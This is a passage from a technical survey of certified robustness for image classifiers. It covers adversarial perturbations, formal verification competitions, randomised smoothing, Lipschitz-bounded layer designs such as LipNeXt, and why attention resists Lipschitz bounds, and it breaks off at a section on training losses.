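# Certified robustness by design and after training: Lipschitz-bounded networks and randomised smoothing

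## What a robustness certificate is and when it can be obtained

An image classifier uses a picture's pixel values to compute a score for every class, then returns the class with the highest score. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to a particular picture below a stated size can alter the class the classifier returns. Researchers have three main ways to obtain one. They can design and train a Lipschitz-bounded network, whose scores never change faster than a known rate. In randomised smoothing, they take an ordinary trained classifier, run it on many copies of the picture with random noise added, and return the majority answer. In formal verification, they leave a trained network unchanged and try to prove the property by computation.

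### Why surviving an attack is not a guarantee

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to change a classifier's prediction. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces a well-known example in which noise too faint for a person to notice makes a network classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on Lipschitz-bounded networks, points out that adversarial perturbations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large.

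The usual way to compute an adversarial example is projected gradient descent (PGD). An attacker who has the network's weights works out which direction of change in each pixel value most increases the network's error, then changes the picture slightly in that direction. The attacker repeats this step, reducing the total change whenever it exceeds the permitted size. Developers use the same procedure for defence in adversarial training, where they generate adversarial examples as the network trains and teach it to classify them correctly.

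A failed attack shows only that one search found no adversarial example. PGD can stop at a point that is locally bad for the classifier while a worse one lies elsewhere. Adversarial training therefore works against an approximation of the worst case, and any error in that approximation makes the classifier look more robust than it is. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, the central paper on smoothing, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note that stronger attacks later broke many of the defences that had looked good against the attacks of their day.

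*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), shows more cleanly that PGD can find no counterexamples even when dozens exist. It reports results on SoundnessBench, a set of 60 problems. The benchmark's designers planted counterexamples in some of the problems, meaning permitted inputs that violate the property under test, and made them hard for PGD to find. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that searches with PGD, found none, while the competition's top verifier, α,β-CROWN, found 45. Because the problems are synthetic, the results can't be used to estimate how often PGD misses counterexamples in ordinary networks.

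### Certificates and the two accuracies

Most work on Lipschitz-bounded networks and smoothing measures the distance between two images in l2, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A certificate for an input is a number r such that the classifier's answer cannot change anywhere within distance r of that input. This number is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest input that changes the answer, which may be much further away. A certificate of 0.3 therefore does not imply that some perturbation of size 0.31 succeeds.

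A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that it classifies correctly. Its certified accuracy at radius r, which some papers call certified robust accuracy, is the share that it classifies correctly with a certificate of at least r. Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 test pictures right, and 550 of those 800 have a certificate of 0.14 or more. Its clean accuracy is 80% and its certified accuracy at 0.14 is 55%. If it still gets 650 pictures right under the best available attack of that size, its true robust accuracy is between 55% and 65%. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a systematic survey of the field, likewise describes attacks as over-estimating robust accuracy and verification as under-estimating it.

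A certificate establishes that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier mistakes a lorry for a ship, a large certificate means that it will make the same mistake throughout the surrounding region. The 200 misclassified pictures in the example above may have certificates too. Certified accuracy leaves them out because a test set includes the correct answers, which a deployed system doesn't have. Brau and colleagues remark that certifying correctness would require access to the truth at the moment of prediction, and that no current approach comes close to this. The user of a deployed system can still be sure that if an attacker moved the picture by less than r before it arrived, the original picture would have received the same answer, right or wrong.

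### How large the radii are

Pixel values are normally stored in 256 levels, from 0 to 255. Cohen and colleagues point out that a perturbation with an l2 radius of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 levels, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25, or a thousand by 8. Changing k values by d levels each gives a distance of √k × d/255, which is 0.99 for a thousand values and 8 levels.

Papers on Lipschitz-bounded networks mostly report certified accuracy at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. The smallest radius allows a single colour value in one pixel to change by 36 levels. If the change is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, each of the 3,072 values can change by about two thirds of a level. A certificate at 0.14 therefore protects against invisible tampering, but not against visible changes such as stickers on a stop sign.

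Verification research more often uses the l∞ measure, which limits the largest change to any single value but lets all values change at once. On a CIFAR-10 picture, an l∞ limit of 2/255 allows some perturbations with an l2 size of 0.43, but it excludes changing one value by 36 levels, which an l2 radius of 0.14 permits. Certified accuracies under the two measures are therefore not comparable.

### A case with an exact answer

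For a linear classifier with two classes the certificate is exact and takes one line. The score is w·x + b, where w holds one weight per input value and b is a constant, and the sign of the score decides the class. The distance from x to the boundary between the classes is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. Take an input with two values, w = (3, 4), b = −2 and x = (0.8, 0.6). The score is 2.4 + 2.4 − 2 = 2.8, the length of w is 5, and the certificate is 0.56. No perturbation δ shorter than that can flip the sign, because w·δ is at most ‖w‖ times the length of δ. The bound is also tight: moving 0.56 straight towards the boundary leads to (0.464, 0.152), where the score is exactly zero, and the slightest step further changes the answer.

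For x = (0.5, 0.2), the same classifier has a score of 0.3 and a certificate of only 0.06. Brau and colleagues use the linear classifier to distinguish certifiability from robustness. It is always certifiable because the formula always works, but it is not robust where its margins are small. A network may also be robust even though nobody can prove it.

Multiplying w and b by ten makes every score ten times larger but doesn't change the radius, because ‖w‖ also grows tenfold. A high score is therefore evidence of robustness only once it is divided by the steepness of the score. A deep network has no single w, and its steepness varies with the input. Lipschitz-bounded networks instead divide by a known upper limit on steepness, which gives a conservative radius.

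### Proving robustness for a network as it stands

Formal verification takes a trained network, an input and a permitted region of perturbations, and searches for the smallest lead that the winning class can have over any other class within that region. If this smallest lead is positive, no permitted perturbation can change the network's answer. The search is hard because networks contain non-linear units, most commonly ReLUs, which pass positive values through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If we fix which ReLUs pass their input through and which output zero, the network becomes a linear function and the search is easy. But n ReLUs have up to 2^n such patterns, or about 2 × 10^90 for n = 300.

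Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the general problem is NP-complete. It is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows an algorithm for such problems that avoids exponential time in the worst case. One half of the proof is immediate: to check a claimed counterexample, run the network on it. For the other half they built logic out of ReLUs. Take a formula made of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false terms with "or". Write true as 1 and false as 0. Then

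1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 if at least one of the three terms is true and 0 if none is, and the max in it is a ReLU. Negation is 1 − q. Add up the outputs for n clauses, and the total reaches n exactly when an assignment satisfies the whole formula. (A further small construction forces the inputs to stay close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that could always decide quickly whether such a network can output n would also decide quickly whether any such formula has a solution, which is the standard NP-complete problem 3-SAT.

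Verifiers are either complete or incomplete. A complete method, given enough time, ends with either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete method is faster but may not reach an answer. It typically replaces each ReLU with a simpler region that contains all its possible behaviour, and computes the worst case over the enlarged set. If the correct class still scores highest in that worst case, the proof is valid. Otherwise, the method returns "unknown", because the network may be vulnerable or the enlarged set may be too large. Li and colleagues cite a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the true radius. The strongest current tools combine the two approaches by computing fast bounds, splitting the problem in two where the bounds are inconclusive, and repeating.

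Verification is hard in the worst case, but it has still progressed a good deal. Katz and colleagues proved properties of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLUs, by putting off each decision about a ReLU until the search required it. Some of the original checks took days or never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 checks on those networks within the limit of 116 seconds each. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues wrote that no exact method had gone beyond networks of about 100,000 activations. By 2026, α,β-CROWN had proved all 18 problems set on VGG-16, an image network with 138 million parameters. In some of those problems, all 150,528 input values could change.

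That last figure makes the field look slightly better than it is, because it covers only eighteen problems and parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty, which depends more on how many ReLUs the permitted changes can switch. On the harder image sets, the best tools in Ladner and colleagues' report settled 160 of 200 problems for CIFAR-100 and 178 of 200 for TinyImageNet, but 33 and 39 of these, respectively, were counterexamples rather than proofs. The networks have under four million parameters, and the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both sets, had removed the cases that a simpler verifier could already prove. Transformers, the architecture behind most recent large models, are harder still. On two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, α,β-CROWN settled 123 of 200 problems. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but α,β-CROWN's figure is the safer guide.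 ACT returned ten incorrect results elsewhere in the competition, and this set offers little chance of exposing a false proof because its designers had filtered out inputs with known counterexamples.

In a test of six networks trained specifically to make verification easier, with 10,000 inputs each, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of the 60,000 checks within the limit of 1,000 seconds per check. Those unfinished checks used about 35 days of computing in total. For one of the networks, 14% of the checks were unfinished. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, called verification an open problem, and the 2026 report repeats the phrase. Verification is now a serious option for small and medium-sized networks, especially those trained for it, but it is not yet a routine way to certify an arbitrary large network.

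### When robustness enters, and how sure the guarantee is

Methods for certified robustness differ in when robustness is added and in what they guarantee, two distinctions that discussions tend to merge. Developers may build robustness in through the architecture and training, or add it after training. Under Li and colleagues' definitions, a deterministic method never certifies a vulnerable input, while a probabilistic method may do so with a probability of at most α, a small number fixed in advance, such as 0.1%.

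| Method | When robustness enters | What the certificate covers | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz-bounded network | Architecture and training | The trained network | Deterministic |
| Randomised smoothing | After training, through added noise | A new, smoothed classifier | Probabilistic |
| Formal verification | Not at this step; it measures what training produced | The trained network, unmodified | Deterministic |
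| Conformal verification | Not at this step | The trained network, unmodified | Probabilistic |

Whether robustness is built in or added afterwards is a separate question from whether the guarantee is deterministic or probabilistic. The two are easy to confuse because the best-known method of building robustness in is deterministic and the best-known method of adding it afterwards is probabilistic. Formal verification starts from a finished network and yields a deterministic proof, but other methods for finished networks give only probabilistic guarantees. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) uses conformal inference, a statistical method that calibrates its bounds on samples, for networks that label every pixel of a picture, because these are too large and complex for existing deterministic techniques. NNV, an entrant in the 2026 competition, offers a similar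 probabilistic option for large networks.

Smoothing is hard to classify both by the type of guarantee it gives and by when it is applied. Anderson and colleagues describe its guarantees as deterministic, whereas Brau and colleagues call them probabilistic, and both are partly right. The theorem that turns a majority into a radius is exact, but nobody can compute the majority of a deep network exactly, so it has to be estimated by sampling, which introduces a chance of error. Smoothing wraps a classifier after training, but it works well only if that classifier copes with noise, which usually takes some training or an extra model.

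Randomised smoothing builds a smoothed classifier, g, from an ordinary network, the base classifier f. For each input, g returns the class that f gives most often under Gaussian noise. The certificate and the clean accuracy that goes with it apply only to g, and f may change its answer under a perturbation far smaller than the certified radius. A developer who certifies a system by smoothing but deploys f with one pass per picture to save time therefore has no guarantee. The exception is the linear classifier, for which Cohen and colleagues show that f and g are identical and that the smoothing formula gives the true distance to the boundary, which is 0.56 in the worked example before any allowance for sampling error.

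## Layers with a built-in Lipschitz bound

For a linear classifier, the certified radius is the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector. Lipschitz-bounded networks extend this calculation to deep networks. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by some distance moves its output by at most L times that distance, and its Lipschitz constant is the smallest such L. The bound applies to the function that maps an image to a list of class scores, because the class label jumps at the boundary between two classes and so cannot be Lipschitz.

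### From margin to radius

Suppose the score function F is L-Lipschitz in l2 and gives class y the highest score at x. A perturbation δ then changes the list of scores by some vector v whose length is at most L‖δ‖. The gap between the scores of y and a rival class j changes by v_y − v_j. For a vector v of fixed length, this difference is largest when v_y and v_j are equal and opposite and all other entries are zero, and it then equals √2 times the length of v. The difference of two scores is therefore √2·L-Lipschitz. If M(x) is the margin, meaning the highest score minus the second highest, no perturbation shorter than

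r = M(x) / (L√2)

can change the answer.

If a network with L = 1 has top two scores of 1.0 and 0.2, the margin is 0.8 and the certified radius is 0.8/√2, or about 0.57. The smallest change that erases the margin lowers the top score by 0.4 and raises the runner-up by 0.4, which moves the score vector by √(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.57. The output cannot move further than the input, so the image must also have moved by at least 0.57. If we knew only that each score was 1-Lipschitz on its own, we would have to assume that both could change by as much as the input does, and we could certify only 0.4.

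Computing the radius takes one pass through the network. Brau and colleagues give a version for other distance measures that changes only the √2, which becomes 2 for l∞. The radius is smaller than the picture's true distance to the nearest boundary unless the margin falls at the full permitted rate all the way there. Much of the design work on these networks goes into making the scores change as fast as the bound allows.

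### Why the bound is useless for an ordinary network

Every network built from standard layers, attention aside, has a finite Lipschitz constant, so the formula also covers networks that nobody designed for it. The trouble is that their constants are unknown and large. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, note that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for fully connected and convolutional networks, and set out the usual substitute. If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together stretch them by at most L₁L₂. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which its weight matrix W lengthens any vector. ReLU never increases a distance, so its constant is 1. For a network with K linear layers and ReLUs between them,

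L ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_K‖.

The product of the layers' norms is a tight bound only when the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, which is rarely so. For example, if one layer doubles one coordinate and halves another, and the next layer does the reverse, the two together change nothing. Their true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of their norms is 4. For ten such pairs in sequence, the product is about a million, while the true constant is still 1.

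Residual blocks, which add a layer's output to its input, have a similar problem. The quick bound for x + f(x) is 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of f, which is loose when f partly cancels x. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, showed that such bounds are loose for conventional residual networks, and designed a block whose residual part is linear. The block then computes x + Wx = (I + W)x, so one can bound the norm of I + W directly.

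Training greatly affects the product bound. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) compared two simple networks that both reached about 45% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The product bound was 7,618.8 for the conventionally trained network and 15.2 for the one whose weight norms were limited throughout training. The paper measures distance as a root mean square over entries, so these figures are not l2 constants, but their ratio of about 500 is the same in l2. The norm-limited network also lost less accuracy as adversarial perturbations grew.

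A better estimate of L would still leave an ordinary network with small certified radii. For example, Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of a ResNet-56, a standard residual network, around one CIFAR-10 picture. The margin is large at the picture itself, 10.2, but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. That is an average drop of roughly 146 per unit of distance, so the network's true constant is above 100. Even with the exact constant, the certified radius here could be no more than 0.07, half the smallest radius that papers usually report. A Lipschitz-bounded network has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same picture.

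### Imposing the bound on the weights

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, however deep it is. The obvious way to ensure this is to divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm. The certificate is then valid, but the division shrinks every direction, not just the one that was too large. If the directions that distinguish a cat from a dog shrink by a tenth in each layer, 32 layers leave about 3% of the original difference, and the margin shrinks with it. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they preserve length in every direction. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) call them fundamental to 1-Lipschitz networks for this reason, but also the main bottleneck in scaling these networks up, because keeping a matrix orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation. Brau and colleagues sort the methods by whether the constraint enters through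 the loss, the formula for the weights, or the optimiser.

Parseval networks, from 2017, use the loss. Training minimises the usual classification error plus the penalty

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm is the root of the sum of squared entries and β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. With suitable step sizes, gradient descent on the penalty alone replaces each singular value s of W (the factors by which W stretches its principal directions) with s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. In practice, developers can afford only a few of these steps after each weight update, and the classification error keeps pulling the weights elsewhere. The matrices end up close to orthogonal, which isn't enough for a proof. If each of 32 layers had a norm of 1.02, the true bound would be 1.88, and a certificate computed with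 L = 1 would be 88% too large.

The second approach makes a violation impossible by computing the weights from a free matrix θ with a formula whose result always has a norm of at most 1. Gradient descent can then update θ without constraint. Most of the research on Lipschitz-bounded networks is about such formulas. In the table, A stands for θ − θᵀ, σ for ReLU and b for a constant vector. D is a diagonal matrix whose i-th diagonal entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ.

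| Layer | Weights W, or output of the whole layer | Preserves length? |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | Yes |
| SOC | W = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | Yes, if the series is long enough |
| AOL | W = θD^(−1/2) | Not in general; never increases it |
| BRO | W = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ | Yes |
| CPL | x − (2/‖θ‖²) θᵀσ(θx + b) | Not in general; never increases distances |
| SLL | x − 2θD⁻¹σ(θᵀx + b) | Not in general; never increases distances |

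The Cayley and SOC (skew orthogonal convolutions) layers both rely on A being skew-symmetric, meaning that transposing it flips its sign. In the Cayley formula, transposing I + A gives I − A, so the factors of WᵀW cancel, leaving I. If A is the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the Cayley formula gives a rotation by a quarter turn. SOC uses the matrix exponential, which turns the same A into a rotation by one radian. BRO takes a θ with fewer columns than rows and reflects across the subspace orthogonal to those columns. For a single column with entries 1 and 1, the reflection sends (x₁, x₂) to (−x₂, −x₁).

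AOL (almost-orthogonal layers) uses a formula that takes less computation and needs no matrix inverse, but it does not guarantee exact orthogonality. Let θ have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Then θᵀθ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), with row sums 2 and 3. Dividing the columns of θ by √2 and √3 gives a matrix with singular values of 1 and 0.41. The layer therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it shrinks one direction by more than half. If the columns of θ are at right angles, the same formula gives an exactly orthogonal matrix. Hu and colleagues report that AOL, CPL and SLL layers are nearly orthogonal after training.

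CPL and SLL build the activation into the layer and subtract the result from the input. Wherever no ReLU switches, the Jacobian of a CPL layer is I − (2/‖θ‖²)θᵀSθ, where S is diagonal with a 1 for each active ReLU and a 0 for each inactive one. The eigenvalues of θᵀSθ lie between 0 and ‖θ‖², so the Jacobian's eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1. Since the Jacobian is symmetric, its norm is at most 1, so the layer never increases the distance between two inputs. SLL keeps this property but replaces ‖θ‖² with the row sums used in AOL, which lets the step size differ between rows.

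A convolution applies the same small grid of weights, the kernel, at every position of an image. It is a linear map, but for 64 channels of 32 by 32 values its full matrix would have 4.3 billion entries, too many to orthogonalise directly in practice. AOL and SOC work on the kernel instead. AOL's convolutional version also sums over kernel positions, while SOC replaces powers of A with repeated convolutions and has to apply this truncated series afresh to every image, even after training. Cayley and BRO layers work on spatial frequencies. A Fourier transform splits a convolution that wraps around at the image's edges into separate small matrices, one per frequency, each as wide as the number of channels. The convolution is 1-Lipschitz exactly when all of these matrices have a norm of at most 1, so the Cayley or BRO formula can be applied to each. Converting the results back would produce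 a kernel as large as the image, so these layers multiply on the frequencies and need two Fourier transforms per layer, both in training and in use.

### Activations that keep the gradient

ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, so it never invalidates a certificate, but it makes certificates smaller than they need to be. It maps −1 and −3 to 0, so later layers cannot recover the distance between them. If half of a layer's ReLUs are inactive, a typical small change loses about half its squared length. After ten such layers, with orthogonal weights in between, about 3% of its length remains. The scores then change far more slowly than L = 1 permits, but the certificate is still computed with L = 1.

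The absolute value is the standard small example. An ordinary network computes |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), using the weights (1, −1) and then (1, 1). Each of these has a norm of √2, so we must divide both by √2 to make each layer 1-Lipschitz. The output is then |x|/2, which has half the slope the bound allows. Brau and colleagues cite a general proof by Anil, Lucas and Grosse that norm-constrained stacks of ReLU layers cannot represent the absolute value while preserving the gradient's length.

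Activations that sort their inputs solve this. MinMax takes inputs in pairs and outputs the larger value first, and GroupSort does the same for larger groups. Around almost any input, sorting only reorders the entries, so a small change in the input produces a change of the same size in the output. With MinMax, a network can compute |x| exactly using steps that each have a Lipschitz constant of 1. It turns x into (x, −x)/√2, sorts the pair into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and combines the two entries with weights (1, −1)/√2.

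Unlike ReLU, an activation with a Lipschitz constant even slightly above 1 increases the network's Lipschitz bound at every layer that uses it. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) replaces GELU, the smooth activation common in transformers, with MinMax because GELU's constant is about 1.12. Twenty GELU layers would multiply a network's bound by about 9.6.

ReLU can still work in these networks if a layer has a residual term, which preserves the slope where ReLU is flat. For example, with θ = 1 and b = 0, a CPL layer on a single value computes x − 2max(0, x) = −|x|, which has slope 1 for negative x and −1 for positive x. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in 2025 that residual 1-Lipschitz networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function arbitrarily closely on a closed, bounded set of inputs. Anil and colleagues had proved a similar result for GroupSort, with distances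 measured in the l∞ norm. Both results are for functions with a single output. Brau and colleagues know of no such theorem for functions with many outputs, such as the score list of a ten-class classifier, so it remains open whether the standard layers can express every 1-Lipschitz classifier.

### LipNeXt, an architecture built from rotations and shifts

LipNeXt imposes the constraint through the optimiser. Its largest versions have one to two billion parameters. Hu and colleagues attribute this scale to updating orthogonal matrices directly, rather than computing them from other parameters, and to replacing convolutions with shifts.

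The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface within the space of all matrices. An ordinary gradient step moves in a straight line and leaves the surface. LipNeXt first discards the part of the gradient that points off the surface, and then moves along the surface. If X is the current matrix, G the ordinary gradient and η the learning rate, the basic update is

X ← X · exp(−(η/2) S), with S = (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2.

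S is skew-symmetric, so its exponential is orthogonal, and a product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal. In two dimensions, the update rotates X by a small angle.

Computing an exact matrix exponential for every weight matrix at every training step would be too slow. But large networks train with small learning rates, so the matrix A inside the exponential is small and a few terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … suffice. LipNeXt stops at A²/2 if the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05. It adds the cubic term up to 0.25 and the fourth-order term up to 1, and computes the exact exponential beyond that. This limits the extra work to five matrix multiplications per update. SOC uses the same series but needs more terms, because its A encodes the whole weight matrix and need not be small.

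Each shortened series introduces a small error. At the 0.05 threshold, the shortest series, which stops at A²/2, lengthens a vector by at most two parts in ten million. But it never shortens one, so the errors can accumulate over many thousands of updates. LipNeXt therefore replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each pass through the training data. This requires a singular value decomposition, which takes a lot of computation but is practical once per pass.

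Another stabiliser adapts Lookahead, an existing technique that every few steps moves the weights back to halfway between their current and earlier values. The average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal (the average of I and −I is zero), so LipNeXt instead adds up the small skew-symmetric updates since the last Lookahead step, halves the sum, and applies it to the earlier matrix. Removing either stabiliser lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.14 on CIFAR-10 by a little under one percentage point.

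Orthogonal matrices of this kind mix the channels at one position of the image, but a classifier must also combine information from different positions. LipNeXt does this by shifting a quarter of the channels by one position, with equal shares moving right, left, up and down. The other channels stay in place. Values that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. The shift only rearranges numbers, so it preserves length exactly and has no weights to constrain. Over successive blocks, information from distant positions reaches each point.

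Hu and colleagues support this choice with a theorem about convolutions that act on one channel, move one position at a time and wrap around at the edges. In the theorem, such a convolution preserves all distances if and only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift with a possible change of sign. A shift preserves distances because it only reorders values. For the converse, they use the Fourier transform to show that a distance-preserving kernel multiplies every frequency by a number of magnitude 1. They deduce that the kernel's entries sum to 1 or −1 and their squares sum to 1, and conclude that only one entry can be non-zero.

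That last step has a gap, because the entries 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 satisfy both conditions, and on a strip three pixels long this kernel does preserve distances. The theorem still holds when the kernel is small relative to the image, as kernels normally are. Magnitude 1 at every frequency means that the kernel has zero overlap with every shifted copy of itself, where overlap is the sum of the products of aligned entries. A kernel with two or more non-zero entries fails this condition, because we can shift a copy so that only its first non-zero entry lines up with the original's last, and the overlap is then the product of those two entries, which is not zero.

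The theorem covers only convolutions that treat each channel separately. Convolutions that mix channels can preserve distances in many other ways, as the Cayley and BRO layers do. LipNeXt recovers some of that freedom by placing orthogonal matrices around the shift. A whole block computes

Z = σ(M Rᵀ 𝒮(R(X + p)) + b),

where X holds the channels at every position, p is a learned value for each position, 𝒮 is the shift, R and M are orthogonal, and σ is here LipNeXt's own activation. R rotates the channels so that different mixtures of features shift in different blocks, Rᵀ undoes the rotation, and M mixes the channels again. Adding p or b moves all inputs by the same amount and leaves the distances between them unchanged.

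In tests on CIFAR-10, shifting a quarter of the channels gave a certified accuracy of 73.2% at a radius of 0.14, compared with 53.6% for shifting none and 67.4% for shifting all of them. Hu and colleagues suspect that shifting every channel destroys information about where features were. The learned position values also supply location information. Without them, filling the edges with zeros worked slightly better than wrapping around, apparently because the zeros mark where the edges are, but wrapping around worked better once the position values were added.

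LipNeXt uses β-Abs for σ, which takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels (0.75 by default) and leaves the rest unchanged. Because it can only flip signs, it preserves the gradient's length, as sorting does. With β = 0.5, it is MinMax in rotated coordinates. Rotating a pair (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂)/√2, taking the absolute value of the first entry and rotating back gives the larger value followed by the smaller. The advantage over MinMax is therefore modest, about half a point of certified accuracy at radius 0.14. The network ends by taking the L2 norm of each channel over all positions, which is also 1-Lipschitz.

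### Why attention does not fit

LipNeXt follows the general layout of modern transformers but omits attention, their central operation. An attention layer takes a sequence of vectors, called tokens, which represent patches of the picture in an image model. It applies a linear map to the tokens, then replaces each token with a weighted average of all the mapped tokens, using weights that depend on dot products between tokens. The input therefore affects both the values being averaged and their weights.

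Kim and colleagues proved that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant. For example, suppose there are three tokens, the single numbers 0, s and −s, and all learned weights are 1. The new value of the first token is an average in which each token's weight is proportional to the exponential of its product with the first token. At 0 all three weights are equal and the average is 0. If the first token moves slightly towards s, the weight of s rises and that of −s falls, and the average changes by about (1 + 2s²)/3 times as much as the token. This factor grows without limit as s increases, from 67 at s = 10 to 6,667 at s = 100.

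Dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz bound because of the dot products and the averaging around the softmax. The softmax itself, which turns the dot products into weights, is Lipschitz. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves the constant in its title, and the values measured in vision transformers with 86 to 632 million parameters were all below it.

Attention is not Lipschitz on unbounded inputs, but it has a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded set, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, show that on such a set the constant grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens. The practical obstacle is the size of the bound, which also depends on how large the tokens can become inside the network. Other parts of a transformer increase it further. Normalisation layers divide by √(variance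 + ε), where ε is a small constant. With ε = 10⁻⁶, they can amplify changes to a nearly uniform input a thousandfold.

Researchers have been trying to make attention Lipschitz since 2020. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between tokens and applied the same weight matrix to both tokens being compared. This L2 attention has a finite Lipschitz constant for inputs of any size, but the proven bound grows roughly as √N log N, where N is the number of tokens. For an image cut into 196 patches and a single attention head of width 64, the bound is about 24 per layer even if all the weight matrices have norm 1. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (July 2026) still lists the dependence on sequence length as a property of this design. *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* (2023) instead used orthogonal linear maps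 and a weighted sum that bounds the softmax. The resulting transformer's deterministic certificates on several language tasks were better than earlier ones for transformers.

*LipsFormer* (2023) also replaced the surrounding parts. It compares tokens by cosine similarity, subtracts the mean in normalisation without dividing by the standard deviation, and scales down the residual branches. A small version reached 82.7% clean accuracy on ImageNet and trained without the usual learning-rate warm-up. These results concern training stability, not certificates. Menon and colleagues point out that the paper reports neither a Lipschitz constant for the whole model nor a certified accuracy, and Newhouse and colleagues note that the method leaves the weight matrices unconstrained during training.

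Newhouse and colleagues constrained every weight matrix in a transformer with 145 million parameters. With a Lipschitz bound below 10, it predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21% of the time, against 39.4% for an unconstrained model. To match the unconstrained model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. A bound that large is a poor guide to the network's real sensitivity. The largest internal value they observed on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model, so the network operates nowhere near its theoretical worst case. But computing a certificate requires dividing by a proven bound, and dividing by 10²⁶⁴ gives a certified radius of practically zero.

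One way around this is to bound attention's Lipschitz constant only near the given image. Havens, Araujo and colleagues used this approach in *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention* to obtain meaningful certificates for vision transformers with unmodified attention. The analysis has to follow each input through the network, so a margin and one fixed constant are no longer enough.

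In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) apply the idea behind CPL to attention by subtracting from each token a small multiple of an attention average, chosen so that the update is a downhill step on a convex function. If the step is small enough, the output is 1-Lipschitz in the token being updated, whatever the number of tokens. They also prove that such transformers can approximate any single-output function that obeys the same limits. However, the constant of 1 applies only while the other tokens stay fixed, and an attacker who alters a picture changes all the patches at once. The layer's constant for changes in the other tokens is finite but depends on the range of inputs. The safe step size also depends on that range, and Furuya and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to determine in each layer of a real network. They also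 cite an anonymous conference submission that uses a related method to construct a 1-Lipschitz attention layer with no dependence on sequence length.

None of this has yet produced a competitive image classifier. Brau and colleagues, writing in 2026, know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training. The CIFAR-10 results collected by Menon and colleagues are consistent with this. *CertViT*, which lowers the bound of an already trained vision transformer with L2 attention, has a clean accuracy of 75.1% but a certified accuracy of only 33.1% at radius 0.14. Their own design, LipShiFT, keeps a transformer's layout but replaces attention with shifts, as LipNeXt does, and reaches a certified accuracy of 65.2% with extra generated training images. That figure depends partly on adjusting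 the Lipschitz constant for dropout (randomly switching off units in training), which they justify empirically but do not prove. A residual convolutional network with the same 49 million parameters, also trained on generated images, reaches 78.1%.

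## Training Lipschitz-bounded networks for large margins

The certified radius of a Lipschitz-bounded network is M/(L√2), where M is the margin between the top two scores. The layers determine L, but only training can make M large. How large M becomes depends on the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

### Why an ordinary loss is not enough

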